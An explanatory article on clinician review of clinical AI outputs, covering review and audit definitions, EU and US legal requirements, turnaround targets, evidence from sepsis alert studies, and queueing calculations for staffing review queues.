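# Human review of clinical AI: turnaround targets, audit coverage and the evidence that review works

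## What human review of clinical AI is and who requires it

In human review of clinical AI, a doctor, nurse or other clinician checks what an AI system has written or recommended for a patient. Hospitals and clinics use these systems to draft notes, mark suspicious areas on scans, flag patients who may be getting worse, answer messages and handle prescription renewal requests. The systems make mistakes, and review by a clinician is the usual safeguard. European law, several US states and the companies that build the underlying models call for review in some form, but they are much less specific about how fast it should happen, how many outputs it should cover, or how to tell whether it works.

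### One message, from draft to audit

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, writes to her clinic through its patient portal to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A language model connected to the clinic's records drafts a reply saying that she can, at the dose on the packet, with food. The draft is an *AI output*, meaning one thing the system produces for one patient. It is wrong because her chart lists chronic kidney disease, and taking ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm kidneys that are already weak.

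The AI's draft is ready at 9.02 and waits in a queue until a physician opens it at 9.31, reads it and presses "accept" at 9.32. A *review* is a clinician's check of a single AI output, ending in acceptance, change, rejection or escalation to someone else. This one is a *pre-release review* because the clinic's software holds every draft until a clinician has decided. The *turnaround time* runs from when the draft is ready to when the software records the decision, which is 30 minutes here. If the clinic has a *turnaround target* of 95% of reviews within 60 minutes, this review counts towards the 95%.

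The clinic could instead have used *retrospective review*, in which the reply goes out at 9.02 and a physician reads it afterwards, perhaps that evening. If the physician notices the kidney disease then, it may well be worth phoning the patient, but she may already have taken the tablets. A monthly report of "100% of messages reviewed" looks the same under both arrangements, so the clinic needs to state in the report which one it used.

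Three months later, a senior doctor draws 200 of the quarter's messages and reads each draft beside the chart and the physician's decision. This is an *audit*, meaning a later, separate check of a set of outputs and their reviews. The auditor checks whether the AI was right and whether the reviewer handled its draft properly, and the ibuprofen message fails on both counts. The audit comes too late to help the woman with the sore knee, but it can show the clinic that its physicians are passing drafts that conflict with the chart, which no single review would reveal.

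"Coverage" can refer to two shares. *Review coverage* is the share of all AI outputs that a clinician reviewed, which is 100% in this clinic. *Audit coverage* is the share that an auditor checked. If the clinic sent 8,000 messages in the quarter and an auditor checked 200, audit coverage was 2.5%. The clinic could reach that overall figure without auditing any messages from one risk group, so audit coverage is of little use unless the clinic reports it separately for each group, such as messages about medicines and messages about appointments.

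### Review as one layer of oversight

The physician at 9.32 is one of several people who should be monitoring this system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs, processes or context of use create a risk. Oversight is deliberate because an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. The framework divides the work into at least three layers.

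In the real-time layer, people correct, halt or override individual outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-generated report for one patient. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and change the system, the task or the way staff work. For example, a designer might retrain a model after seeing that its performance has drifted. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital compliance officer orders a retraining based on patient reports.

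Pre-release review belongs to the real-time layer, and audit provides evidence for the other two. Retrospective review is harder to place because it deals with one output at a time, like real-time oversight, but may come after the harm that real-time oversight is meant to prevent. Each layer is also a role, and one person can hold several. A physician who sees a third bad ibuprofen draft in a week can reject it and also report the pattern upwards. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a clinical lead then suspends the AI for the affected uses and reports the problem to the vendor.

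Under the framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The first is handover, where a human takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where a human spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. The third is synergy, where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone, which requires the human to leave good outputs unchanged as well as fix bad ones. Reviewing drafts in a queue is mostly an attempt at error detection.

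To catch an error, a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and time to act. Several of these conditions are outside the reviewer's control. If the clinic's screen shows the draft reply without the list of diagnoses, a conscientious physician can still miss the patient's kidney disease. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

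This framework comes from a preprint that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. The group tried its documentation template on four cases, including medical diagnostics and automated insulin delivery, and found that it revealed gaps in responsibility. This is some evidence that the template helps people think, but not that hospitals using it harm fewer patients.

### Three questions with separate answers

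The measures in use for clinical review assess whether the review was on time, whether review and audit covered the outputs they should have, with a record to prove it, and whether the reviewers caught the errors.

Turnaround time answers the first of these questions. Answering the second requires the two coverage figures and *record completeness*, the share of all AI outputs for which every required log entry exists and can be linked. The main measure for the third is the *catch rate*, the share of erroneous outputs that reviewers correct or reject. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, so a clinic also has to count each *false override*, a correct output that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects.

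Suppose a model drafts 1,000 patient messages a week, and 40 of them contain a clinically important error. Physicians review all 1,000 within the hour and correct 10 of the 40, and the software logs every step. The clinic can report 100% on time, 100% review coverage and 100% record completeness, but its catch rate is 25%, and 30 wrong messages reach patients. The first three figures would be the same whether the physicians caught all 40 errors or none.

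A second clinic catches 38 of its 40 errors but takes two days to review each message, and by then many patients have already decided for themselves whether to take the ibuprofen. At a third clinic, the physicians are quick and careful, but the software loses the log entries for one in three messages, so the clinic could not show that it was the safest of the three even if it was.

The measures are logically independent, but pressure to improve one can worsen another. Reviewers can meet a 60-minute target most quickly by simply pressing "accept", and Gaube and colleagues write that productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance undermine oversight. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, adds to this risk, and training may not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review by Sánchez (2026), includes a trial in which wrong advice from a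 model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. It splits this duty between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In medicine the deployer is normally the hospital or clinic.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article sets no review time and no share of outputs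 to review. Its only number is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to do all of these things, but it does not oblige a clinician to do them for every output. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) analyse an AI system that sorts prostate MRI scans. When the system is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output stands as the final diagnosis. Radiologists see only the remaining scans, so review coverage is below 100% by design. They treat this as a high-risk system to which the oversight articles apply in full, and conclude that guidance on how to carry out that oversight is still limited.

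Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the second paragraph requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs (covered in a later section) and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The third paragraph leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff and resources. Article 26 again sets no turnaround time in minutes and no percentage of cases to review.

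A hospital could still face a legal time limit for review through the provider's instructions for use. Article 26 of the Act obliges deployers to follow those instructions, and Article 14 allows the provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions called for a radiologist to read every flagged scan within an hour, the hospital would, on a plain reading, have to arrange it.

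Neither article binds hospitals yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Guidance that predates the change can mislead hospitals. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals published in June, still uses the August 2026 date.

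The later date applies to most diagnostic AI. Medical device software in class IIa, IIb or III needs an outside conformity assessment, and Shojaei and colleagues explain that this automatically makes it high-risk. A proposal during the negotiations would have taken medical devices out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, but the final compromise kept them in, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

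The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page sets out article by article, leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone. Two other changes affect their reach:

- By August 2027 the European Commission must adopt rules that may limit certain duties for regulated products, provided that sector law already gives equivalent protection. Article 14 is among those duties and Article 26 is not. The case for limiting Article 14 in medicine looks thin, since Shojaei and colleagues found that the EU's medical device regulation only partly addresses human oversight.
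- A system already on the market before the relevant date escapes the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some hospitals could thus use an older tool for years with no duty under Article 26.

The ibuprofen message is harder to classify. Dennstädt and colleagues place diagnostic imaging tools, clinical decision support and patient triage in the high-risk group, and chatbots that give general health information in a more lightly regulated group whose main duty is transparency. A drafted reply about one patient's medicines has features of both groups. Its classification depends largely on the manufacturer's declared purpose, which determines whether the software is a medical device. The Act might not require a European clinic to review every such draft, even if the clinic has good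 reasons to do so.

### What US states and AI developers require

In the United States, the rule closest to the ibuprofen message is California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law makes review an alternative to disclosure, but sets no time limit for review and no minimum share of messages to be reviewed. When the physician accepted the ibuprofen draft in one minute, that approval removed the patient's only notice that a machine had written it.

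Other states go further for particular uses. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it. This effectively requires 100% coverage, but the law sets no deadline for the review. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from generating therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans in mental health care unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

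Under California's Senate Bill 1120, which covers insurers, only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, whatever an AI tool recommends. The section of the state's health code that the bill amended already gave health plans five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. These deadlines run from when the plan has the information it needs until it makes its decision, so they don't limit how long or how briefly the professional looks at the AI's recommendation.

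The companies that supply the models also set terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but do not define appropriate involvement. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review content before release when a healthcare product gives advice directly to consumers, which in effect means reviewing every such output. Neither policy requires evidence that the professional catches errors. They also set no time limit for review, so a clinic has to choose its own. Both companies revise these terms, so a clinic should check the current version and its own contract.

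## Setting turnaround targets for review

A clinic that chooses its own review time also has to decide when to start counting and whether the target applies when the clinic is closed. "Within an hour" could mean an hour from when the patient wrote or from when the AI finished its draft, and it could apply on a Sunday night or only during opening hours. Two clinics with the same target could therefore give their patients very different service.

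### The six parts of a target

The clinic in the ibuprofen example might write its target as: "On weekdays from 8.00 to 17.00, a clinician will record a decision on 95% of drafted messages within 60 minutes of the draft being ready, except for messages that the patient withdraws." This target specifies the start and end events, percentile, time limit, hours of operation and permitted exclusions. Changing any of these can change the reported result even if clinicians review messages no faster.

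Starting the clock when the physician opens the draft, rather than when the draft is ready, would reduce the recorded time for the ibuprofen review from 30 minutes to one by leaving out the wait. If the clock starts too early, the figure mixes several delays. England's waiting-time data for scans start at the patient's referral, and the Royal College of Radiologists considers the data available before August 2023 too weak to show the lack of capacity in radiology departments. The start should also be hard to postpone. US federal limits on insurers' decisions run from receipt of the request, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, but under California's limits, described earlier, a plan could delay the start by asking for more information.

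The clinic also needs to say whose decision completes a review. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023), the national guidance on reporting times for scans, counts a trainee's provisional report towards its most urgent time limits. It also lets departments issue a standard automated report for examinations that don't need a formal written one. A clinic reviewing AI outputs shouldn't copy the rule on automated reports, because software could then complete 100% of reviews on time with no clinician involved.

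Alerts also need a target for how soon someone acts, since a nurse can acknowledge a warning and then do nothing about it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) calls this measure *time-to-action*. It defines the measure as the time from recognising a meaningful signal to initiating an appropriate response, but its example for acute kidney injury runs until the response is complete. Hours may pass between requesting a specialist consultation and getting one, so a hospital has to use one definition consistently. For radiology alerts, an audit template from the Royal College of Radiologists sets a target of 100% both for reports read and for reports acted on appropriately. If no action is necessary, staff should write that in the patient's notes.

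A percentile target allows for the occasional difficult case but doesn't limit how late that case may be. Some laboratories add a second percentile with a later deadline. *Turnaround times* (Dear, 2025), a hospital pathology department's user manual, cites provisional expectations of 80% of cases within seven calendar days and 90% within ten. NHS England sets an absolute limit of four weeks for every scan. The clinic could do something similar by sending any draft still open after four hours to a named senior physician.

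Whether a target counts only opening hours matters most at weekends. Suppose a clinic has a one-hour target, counts only opening hours, and is closed from 17.00 on Friday to 8.00 on Monday. If a draft is ready at 16.50 on Friday, a review at 8.50 on Monday meets the target, although the patient has waited 64 hours. Croal and Godber (2026) anticipate this problem in *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results*, guidance for UK laboratories. They consider contact on the next working day adequate for some tests, but only if the laboratory identifies the result out of hours between Sunday and Thursday.

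Exclusions are the easiest part of a turnaround target to abuse, because a manager who can remove late items afterwards can meet any target. The clinic should therefore fix the list of exclusions in advance and report how many items each one removed. Clinics may be tempted to exclude items delayed by staff shortages. NHS England's limits assume full staffing, but hospitals that miss them for lack of staff still have to show that they are using their existing capacity as productively as possible.

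### Counting late and open reviews

Suppose the limit is one hour and clinicians review 100 drafts in a day, 90 with a turnaround time of 10 minutes and 10 with a turnaround time of five hours. The mean is 39 minutes and the median is 10 minutes, but only 90% of the reviews met the limit, and ten patients waited five hours. These cases don't show in the mean because the many quick reviews offset the few slow ones. Reviewers could also lower the mean by rushing the easy drafts, and very short reviews are themselves a warning sign.

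CMS (2026), the US agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, has proposed that insurers publish both the mean and the median time they take to decide on requests for drugs. A mean far above the median suggests that some cases take very long, but it doesn't show how many, so a clinic still needs the percentage of cases completed within the limit. CMS also proposes that many of these insurers report separate counts of requests for which they extended their own deadline, which would make it harder to use extensions to hide delays.

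A review that nobody has finished has no turnaround time at all, so it can drop out of the figures entirely. Suppose 200 drafts became ready this morning, each more than an hour ago. Clinicians finished 190 of them within the hour, and 10 are still open. There are two ways to calculate compliance:

- On closed items only, it is 190 ÷ 190, or 100%.
- On all items due, it is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%.

The second figure is the right one, because the 10 open drafts have already missed the limit. Counting only closed items would also let clinicians leave the most awkward drafts open indefinitely and still report 100%. The calculation should include only items that are *due*, meaning their time limit has run out. A draft that became ready 20 minutes ago should stay out until its hour is up, even if someone has already reviewed it, because otherwise quick reviews would be counted before slow ones.

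Leaving out alerts that nobody reviewed can substantially change turnaround figures. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it generated 31,591 alerts across five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Counting only the evaluated alerts would raise the one-hour figure to about 60% and the three-hour figure to 82%, and would remove about 3,500 alerts from the report.

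Unfinished items may also be the most dangerous. According to the insurer ProAssurance, most harm in anatomic pathology comes from never communicating a diagnosis, rather than from missing a narrow time limit. It cites a statement by US pathology organisations which suggests that policies should focus on ensuring timely communication instead of requiring it within 30 minutes or an hour. This is a reasonable argument against very tight limits and a stronger one for counting unfinished items.

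Percentages can make large numbers look small. The Independent reported that 745,290 scans in England, 2% of the total, waited more than four weeks for a report in 2023. A clinic should therefore give the number of late items beside the percentage, along with the age of the oldest item still open.

All of these figures depend on good timestamps. When NHS England introduced its limits, the national dataset recorded time in whole days and did not record how urgent a referral was, so the agency could not check nationally whether hospitals met its four-hour and 12-hour limits. Its reporting format also has a column for cases where the turnaround time is "not known". A clinic with a 60-minute target needs software that logs both events at least to the minute, and its reports should show drafts with missing times separately instead of dropping them.

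### Measurement, objective and commitment

A *measurement* describes what happened, such as clinicians finishing 93% of last month's reviews within an hour. An *internal objective* is what the clinic aims for, such as 95%. A *contractual commitment* is what one organisation owes another. For example, a company that supplies reviewing physicians might promise the clinic 90% and accept a lower fee if it falls short. Companies that run online services call these three a service level indicator, a service level objective and a service level agreement.

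In this example the reviewers have missed the objective without breaching the contract, so the clinic has time to fix the problem before anyone owes money. If the contract also required 95%, the first sign of trouble would be a breach, and the company would have a financial reason to argue about exclusions. The parties should agree in advance who measures turnaround and from which log.

Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), accredited US hospitals must, from January 2026, state in writing the acceptable time between a critical test result becoming available and staff reporting it. The Joint Commission leaves the length of that time to each hospital, which must separately evaluate how promptly its staff report results.

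### Deriving the limit from the harm

The time limit should depend on how soon an error would harm the patient and whether anyone could still undo it. In pre-release review, a wrong draft can't hurt anyone while it sits in the queue, so the limit should depend on how much harm the wait could cause. The woman with the sore knee may take ibuprofen from her own cupboard if nobody answers her. Holding a correct stroke alert for review endangers the patient by delaying treatment.

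By the time retrospective review catches an error, it has already reached the patient. If the harm becomes hard to undo after time *T* and correcting the error takes time *C*, the review must finish within *T* − *C*. Suppose the clinic sends the ibuprofen reply unreviewed, and its physicians judge that the patient must hear of the mistake within 24 hours. If staff may need six hours to reach her, the review must finish within 18. If reaching her could take longer than 24 hours, no retrospective target is short enough, and the clinic should review such messages before release.

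Retrospective review needs a second target, for the time from finding an error to correcting it. That time should run until the patient, or the clinician who relied on the output, knows about the correction, because a patient may still be taking the wrong tablets after the record is edited. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* call for providers to have a written procedure for communicating later additions to a report (addenda). For urgent laboratory results, Croal and Godber recommend recording who gave the result, who received it and when. They also recommend a protocol for cases where staff can't reach the referring team, which a clinic correcting AI errors would need too.

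The targets in the following table are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and each clinic would have to replace them with targets based on its own physicians' judgement.

| AI output | How soon harm could follow | Whether staff could undo it | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke alert | Minutes, if a real stroke goes untreated | Often not | 95% within 5 minutes at all hours, with a call to a second specialist at 10 minutes |
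| Draft patient message | Hours to days | Often, by phoning the patient | Before release: 95% within 60 minutes during opening hours, with a senior physician taking over at 4 hours |
| Visit note | Days, or sooner if another clinician relies on it | Usually, by amending the note and telling its readers | Before release: 95% within 24 hours, and always before a referral goes out |
| Prescription renewal | Days, through a wrong dose or a missed one | Partly | Before release: 95% within one working day, and always before the patient's supply runs out |

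A single limit for each type of output is still fairly crude. A message that mentions chest pain should not wait 60 minutes behind questions about appointments, so the clinic needs a faster route for it. Croal and Godber make a similar distinction between patients, advising laboratories to agree higher potassium thresholds for phoning about people with known kidney disease. They also warn against saturating the system with urgent calls. If a clinic marks half its messages as urgent, the label will no longer help physicians decide what to open first. The clinic has to calculate separately whether it has enough reviewers to meet its limits.

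### Clocks from other clinical work

The laws and developer policies described earlier set no time limit for a clinician's review of an AI output. Thongprayoon and colleagues make time-to-action a central measure for clinical AI and explain how to measure it, but they don't say how short it should be. A professional body may have published a limit for a particular kind of tool. Even if none has, clinics can adapt time limits already used elsewhere in healthcare.

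Laboratories come closest to using the harm-based reasoning above. Croal and Godber's biochemistry guidance has one category for rapid communication within two hours, usually by telephone, and another for contact with a general practitioner or out-of-hours service within 24 hours. For example, a potassium level of 6.5 mmol/L or more belongs in the two-hour category. Under the guidance, these thresholds are starting points, and each laboratory should agree its own with the clinicians who use the results.

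In radiology, NHS England's clock runs from acquisition of the images to a verified report that the referring clinician can see. For CT and MRI scans the limits are:

- under four hours for emergency department patients and acutely unwell inpatients
- 12 hours for other urgent inpatients
- 24 hours for non-urgent inpatients
- three days for outpatients on the faster cancer diagnosis pathway
- seven days for other urgent outpatients and urgent referrals from general practitioners
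- 28 days for routine cases.

The tiers are ordered by clinical urgency, but the last limit, four weeks, is partly a staffing compromise. NHS England set it with the current workforce in mind and describes it as a step towards a shorter limit, perhaps two weeks. Hospitals were already reporting 99% of examinations within four weeks in the last quarter of 2021/22, before the guidance existed. The limit was still in place in December 2025, when a health minister confirmed it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A clinic that borrows the NHS tiers should check whether each one reflects what patients need or what departments could manage.

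The US limits on prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment in advance, have more legal force. Since January 2026, a CMS rule has required most of the insurers and state programmes it covers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (CMS, 2024). The rule excludes drugs, but CMS (2026) has proposed limits for those too, including 24 hours for urgent requests and 72 hours for standard ones at plans sold on the federal insurance exchanges, starting in October 2027. The drug rule was still a proposal on 21 September 2026, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization API* page.

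Two features of this system would suit AI review. According to the JD Supra summary, insurers must generally respond "as expeditiously as" the patient's health requires. The 72 hours or seven days are only the outer limit. A clinic could adopt the same wording so that its physicians don't treat a 60-minute limit as permission to take 60 minutes. Insurers must also publish their figures every year, which makes it harder to quietly drop an embarrassing target.

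### Whether faster review helps patients

A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues compared patients whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed by then. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that 6,877 patients at the five hospitals met the criteria for sepsis. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with confirmation within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies that about 14% of patients died in the faster group and 18% in the other.

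The study was observational, so it can't establish that faster confirmation saved lives. Anything that affected both speed and survival could have produced the gap. Patients with textbook symptoms may get quicker confirmation and also respond better to treatment. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. If clinicians rush to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die, the study would instead understate the benefit. Statistical adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers measured.

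Confirming an alert also requires agreeing with it, so under the study's definition, a patient whose physician wrongly dismissed an alert within a minute would count among those without timely confirmation. The comparison therefore partly measures whether clinicians were right. It also provides little information about false alarms, which matter a great deal for workload because clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

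Some later accounts are less careful. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* states that mortality fell when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours, and treats this as evidence that such alerts can improve outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, says that a prospective trial showed reduced mortality. The study was prospective, meaning that the researchers followed patients forward in time, but it was observational, not an experiment.

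Newer reviews include stronger designs, but they address a different question. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, found that only three of its 11 studies examined clinical outcomes. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomly assigned groups of patients to the AI alert or standard care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91).

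Both results compare having an alert with not having one. To test the speed of review, a hospital would have to keep the AI and reviewers the same and randomly assign outputs to shorter or longer time limits. Such a trial would be hard to justify for sepsis alerts but feasible for visit notes. Without one, the case for reviewing sepsis alerts quickly rests mainly on the general benefit of early treatment. That reasoning doesn't automatically apply to messages or notes, where a delay of a few hours often makes little difference.

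A short turnaround target also helps little if the alerts are poor. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that a widely used commercial sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in an external validation covering 38,455 hospitalisations. About 88 of every 100 alerts were therefore false, and the model raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of this model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's failings, and a shorter deadline would have fixed none of these problems.

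## Staffing the review queue

A clinic with enough reviewer time to check a day's drafts can still miss its turnaround target, because drafts arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. A queue can form in a busy half-hour even if the same reviewers sit idle later in the morning. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets a clinic estimate how long drafts will wait.

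### Calculating the wait

The estimate depends on the *arrival rate* (how many outputs need review each hour), the *review time* (the average time a reviewer spends on one output) and the number of reviewers on duty. Together these determine *utilisation*, the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up.

Suppose an AI system drafts 40 patient messages an hour and a physician needs 4 minutes to review each one. That creates 160 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy 2.67 reviewers. Two reviewers could not keep up. Utilisation would be 89% with three reviewers (2.67 ÷ 3) and 67% with four.

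The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic, gives the chance that a new draft finds every reviewer busy and has to wait. If *n* is the number of reviewers, *a* is the workload in reviewers (2.67 here) and *u* is the utilisation, then:

- *L* = (*a*ⁿ ÷ *n*!) ÷ (1 − *u*)
- chance of waiting = *L* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *L*)

The symbol *n*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For three reviewers, *L* is 28.44 and the other terms add up to 7.22, so the chance of waiting is 28.44 ÷ 35.67, or 80%.

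Two more formulas turn this chance into minutes:

- mean wait = chance of waiting × review time ÷ (*n* − *a*)
- 95th percentile of the wait = review time ÷ (*n* − *a*) × ln(chance of waiting ÷ 0.05)

With three reviewers, the review time divided by (*n* − *a*) is 12 minutes, so the mean wait is about 10 minutes and 95% of drafts wait less than 33 minutes. With a fourth reviewer, the mean wait falls to about 1 minute and 95% of drafts wait less than about 6 minutes. The wait ends when a reviewer opens the draft, so turnaround time also includes the review itself.

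| Reviewers | Review time | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 min | 89% | 80% | 10 min | 33 min |
| 4 | 4 min | 67% | 38% | 1 min | 6 min |
| 4 | 5 min | 83% | 66% | 5 min | 19 min |
| 4 | 6 min | 100% | – | keeps growing | keeps growing |
| 5 | 6 min | 80% | 55% | 3 min | 14 min |

Erlang C assumes that outputs arrive independently and at random around a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that all reviewers take the next draft from one shared queue and do nothing else. Real clinics usually don't meet these assumptions, since patients send more messages on Monday morning than on Thursday afternoon and physicians leave the queue to see patients. A clinic should therefore do the calculation for its busiest hours and treat the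 answer as optimistic.

The table also shows that removing one of four reviewers at 67% utilisation would make the mean wait more than eight times as long. A manager might make this mistake to save money, because the four reviewers appear to have a third of their time to spare.

### How a time target can shorten the check

If a careful review, including a look at the patient's diagnoses and medicines, takes 6 minutes instead of 4, forty drafts an hour need 240 minutes of work, which is all the time that four reviewers have. The backlog still tends to grow through the day, because reviewers can't recover the minutes they lose when the queue is briefly empty. With only three reviewers, it grows by about 10 drafts an hour, and after three hours a new draft would wait about an hour before anyone opened it.

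The three reviewers can meet a 60-minute target again by going back to 4 minutes a draft. At that speed they can handle 45 drafts an hour, and about 99% of reviews finish within 60 minutes. The clinic's turnaround report would show the improvement, but not that reviewers had cut the two minutes in which a physician would have opened the chart and seen the kidney disease that makes ibuprofen dangerous.

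Reviewers can start reading faster without being told to, because they see the queue getting longer and have no other way to shorten it. The shorter review time can then become permanent if the clinic uses the average from its log in the Erlang C formula, because three reviewers will then appear to be enough. It is safer to measure review time on a sample of drafts that physicians check without time pressure, and to confirm that they catch errors at that speed.

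### What to do when reviewers can't keep up

A clinic has several alternatives to faster reading, and each has a cost:

- **Hold the outputs.** Drafts stay in the queue until someone has time to review them properly, and the clinic reports that it missed its target. This is reasonable for routine messages and most visit notes, but not for a stroke alert.
- **Call in more reviewers.** A fifth reviewer would bring the mean wait down to 3 minutes at the careful pace, but only once the backlog has gone. Five reviewers can check 50 drafts an hour while 40 more arrive, so clearing a backlog of 30 takes about three hours. The clinic needs to call early.
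- **Narrow the AI's use.** If the system stopped drafting replies to a quarter of the messages, 30 drafts an hour would arrive and four careful reviewers would have a mean wait of about 3 minutes. Someone still has to answer the other 10 messages, so this works best if other staff can take them.
- **Return to the manual process.** Clinicians write the replies themselves, or read scans in the order they arrive. A clinic that cut staff when it introduced the AI may no longer have enough people to do this.

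The clinic should decide in advance which of these to use and when, so that reviewers don't have to decide in the middle of a busy shift. For example, a duty manager might call the on-call physician when the oldest unopened draft reaches 30 minutes, and switch off drafting for routine questions if it reaches 60.

### Who waits longer when urgent cases go first

In a priority queue, reviewers open urgent items before routine ones, whatever order they arrived in. This shortens the wait for urgent items and lengthens it for routine ones. If both kinds take equally long to review, the mean wait across all items is the same as it would be if reviewers opened them in order of arrival.

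In the example with three reviewers and 4-minute reviews, the mean wait is 9.6 minutes. Suppose 10% of drafts are urgent and reviewers take those first, but always finish the draft they are working on. Urgent drafts then wait 1.2 minutes on average and the rest wait 10.5, which seems a very good trade. If the AI marks half of all drafts as urgent, those drafts wait 1.9 minutes on average and the other half wait 17.2. The sender of an urgent message that the AI fails to mark then waits longer, on average, than if the clinic had no priority system.

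Radiology departments already face this problem with computer-aided triage devices, which flag scans that may show a time-critical condition and move them up the reading list. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have modelled the effect mathematically. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compares a department that reads scans in order of arrival with one that reads flagged scans first. In both, emergency requests from physicians go ahead of everything else. The researchers assumed that a radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and resumes it later. They checked their equations against simulations.

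In one scenario, a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time, and 10% of patients have the disease. The device flags 95% of the scans with the disease and 12% of those without it. It would cut the average wait for patients with the disease from 40 minutes to roughly 4. Unflagged scans, including the 5% of diseased scans that the device misses, would wait about 50 minutes instead of 40.

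The benefit depends heavily on staffing. Thompson and colleagues found that the device saved only a few minutes in a quiet department, busy 30% of the time, because there was hardly any queue. They also found that it saved less time with two radiologists than with one. The Erlang C formula suggests that adding a second radiologist to the busy department would cut the mean wait from 40 minutes to about 2 for every patient, flagged or not. A radiologist costs far more than a software licence, but a hospital that buys triage software to cope with a staff shortage should know how much hiring another radiologist could shorten waits.

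Thompson and colleagues also estimated how much the minutes saved would improve stroke outcomes, using a meta-analysis in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began. This estimate is the weakest part of the work because it assumes that every minute saved in the reading queue brings treatment forward by a minute. If the treatment team isn't ready, the patient gains nothing from an earlier reading.

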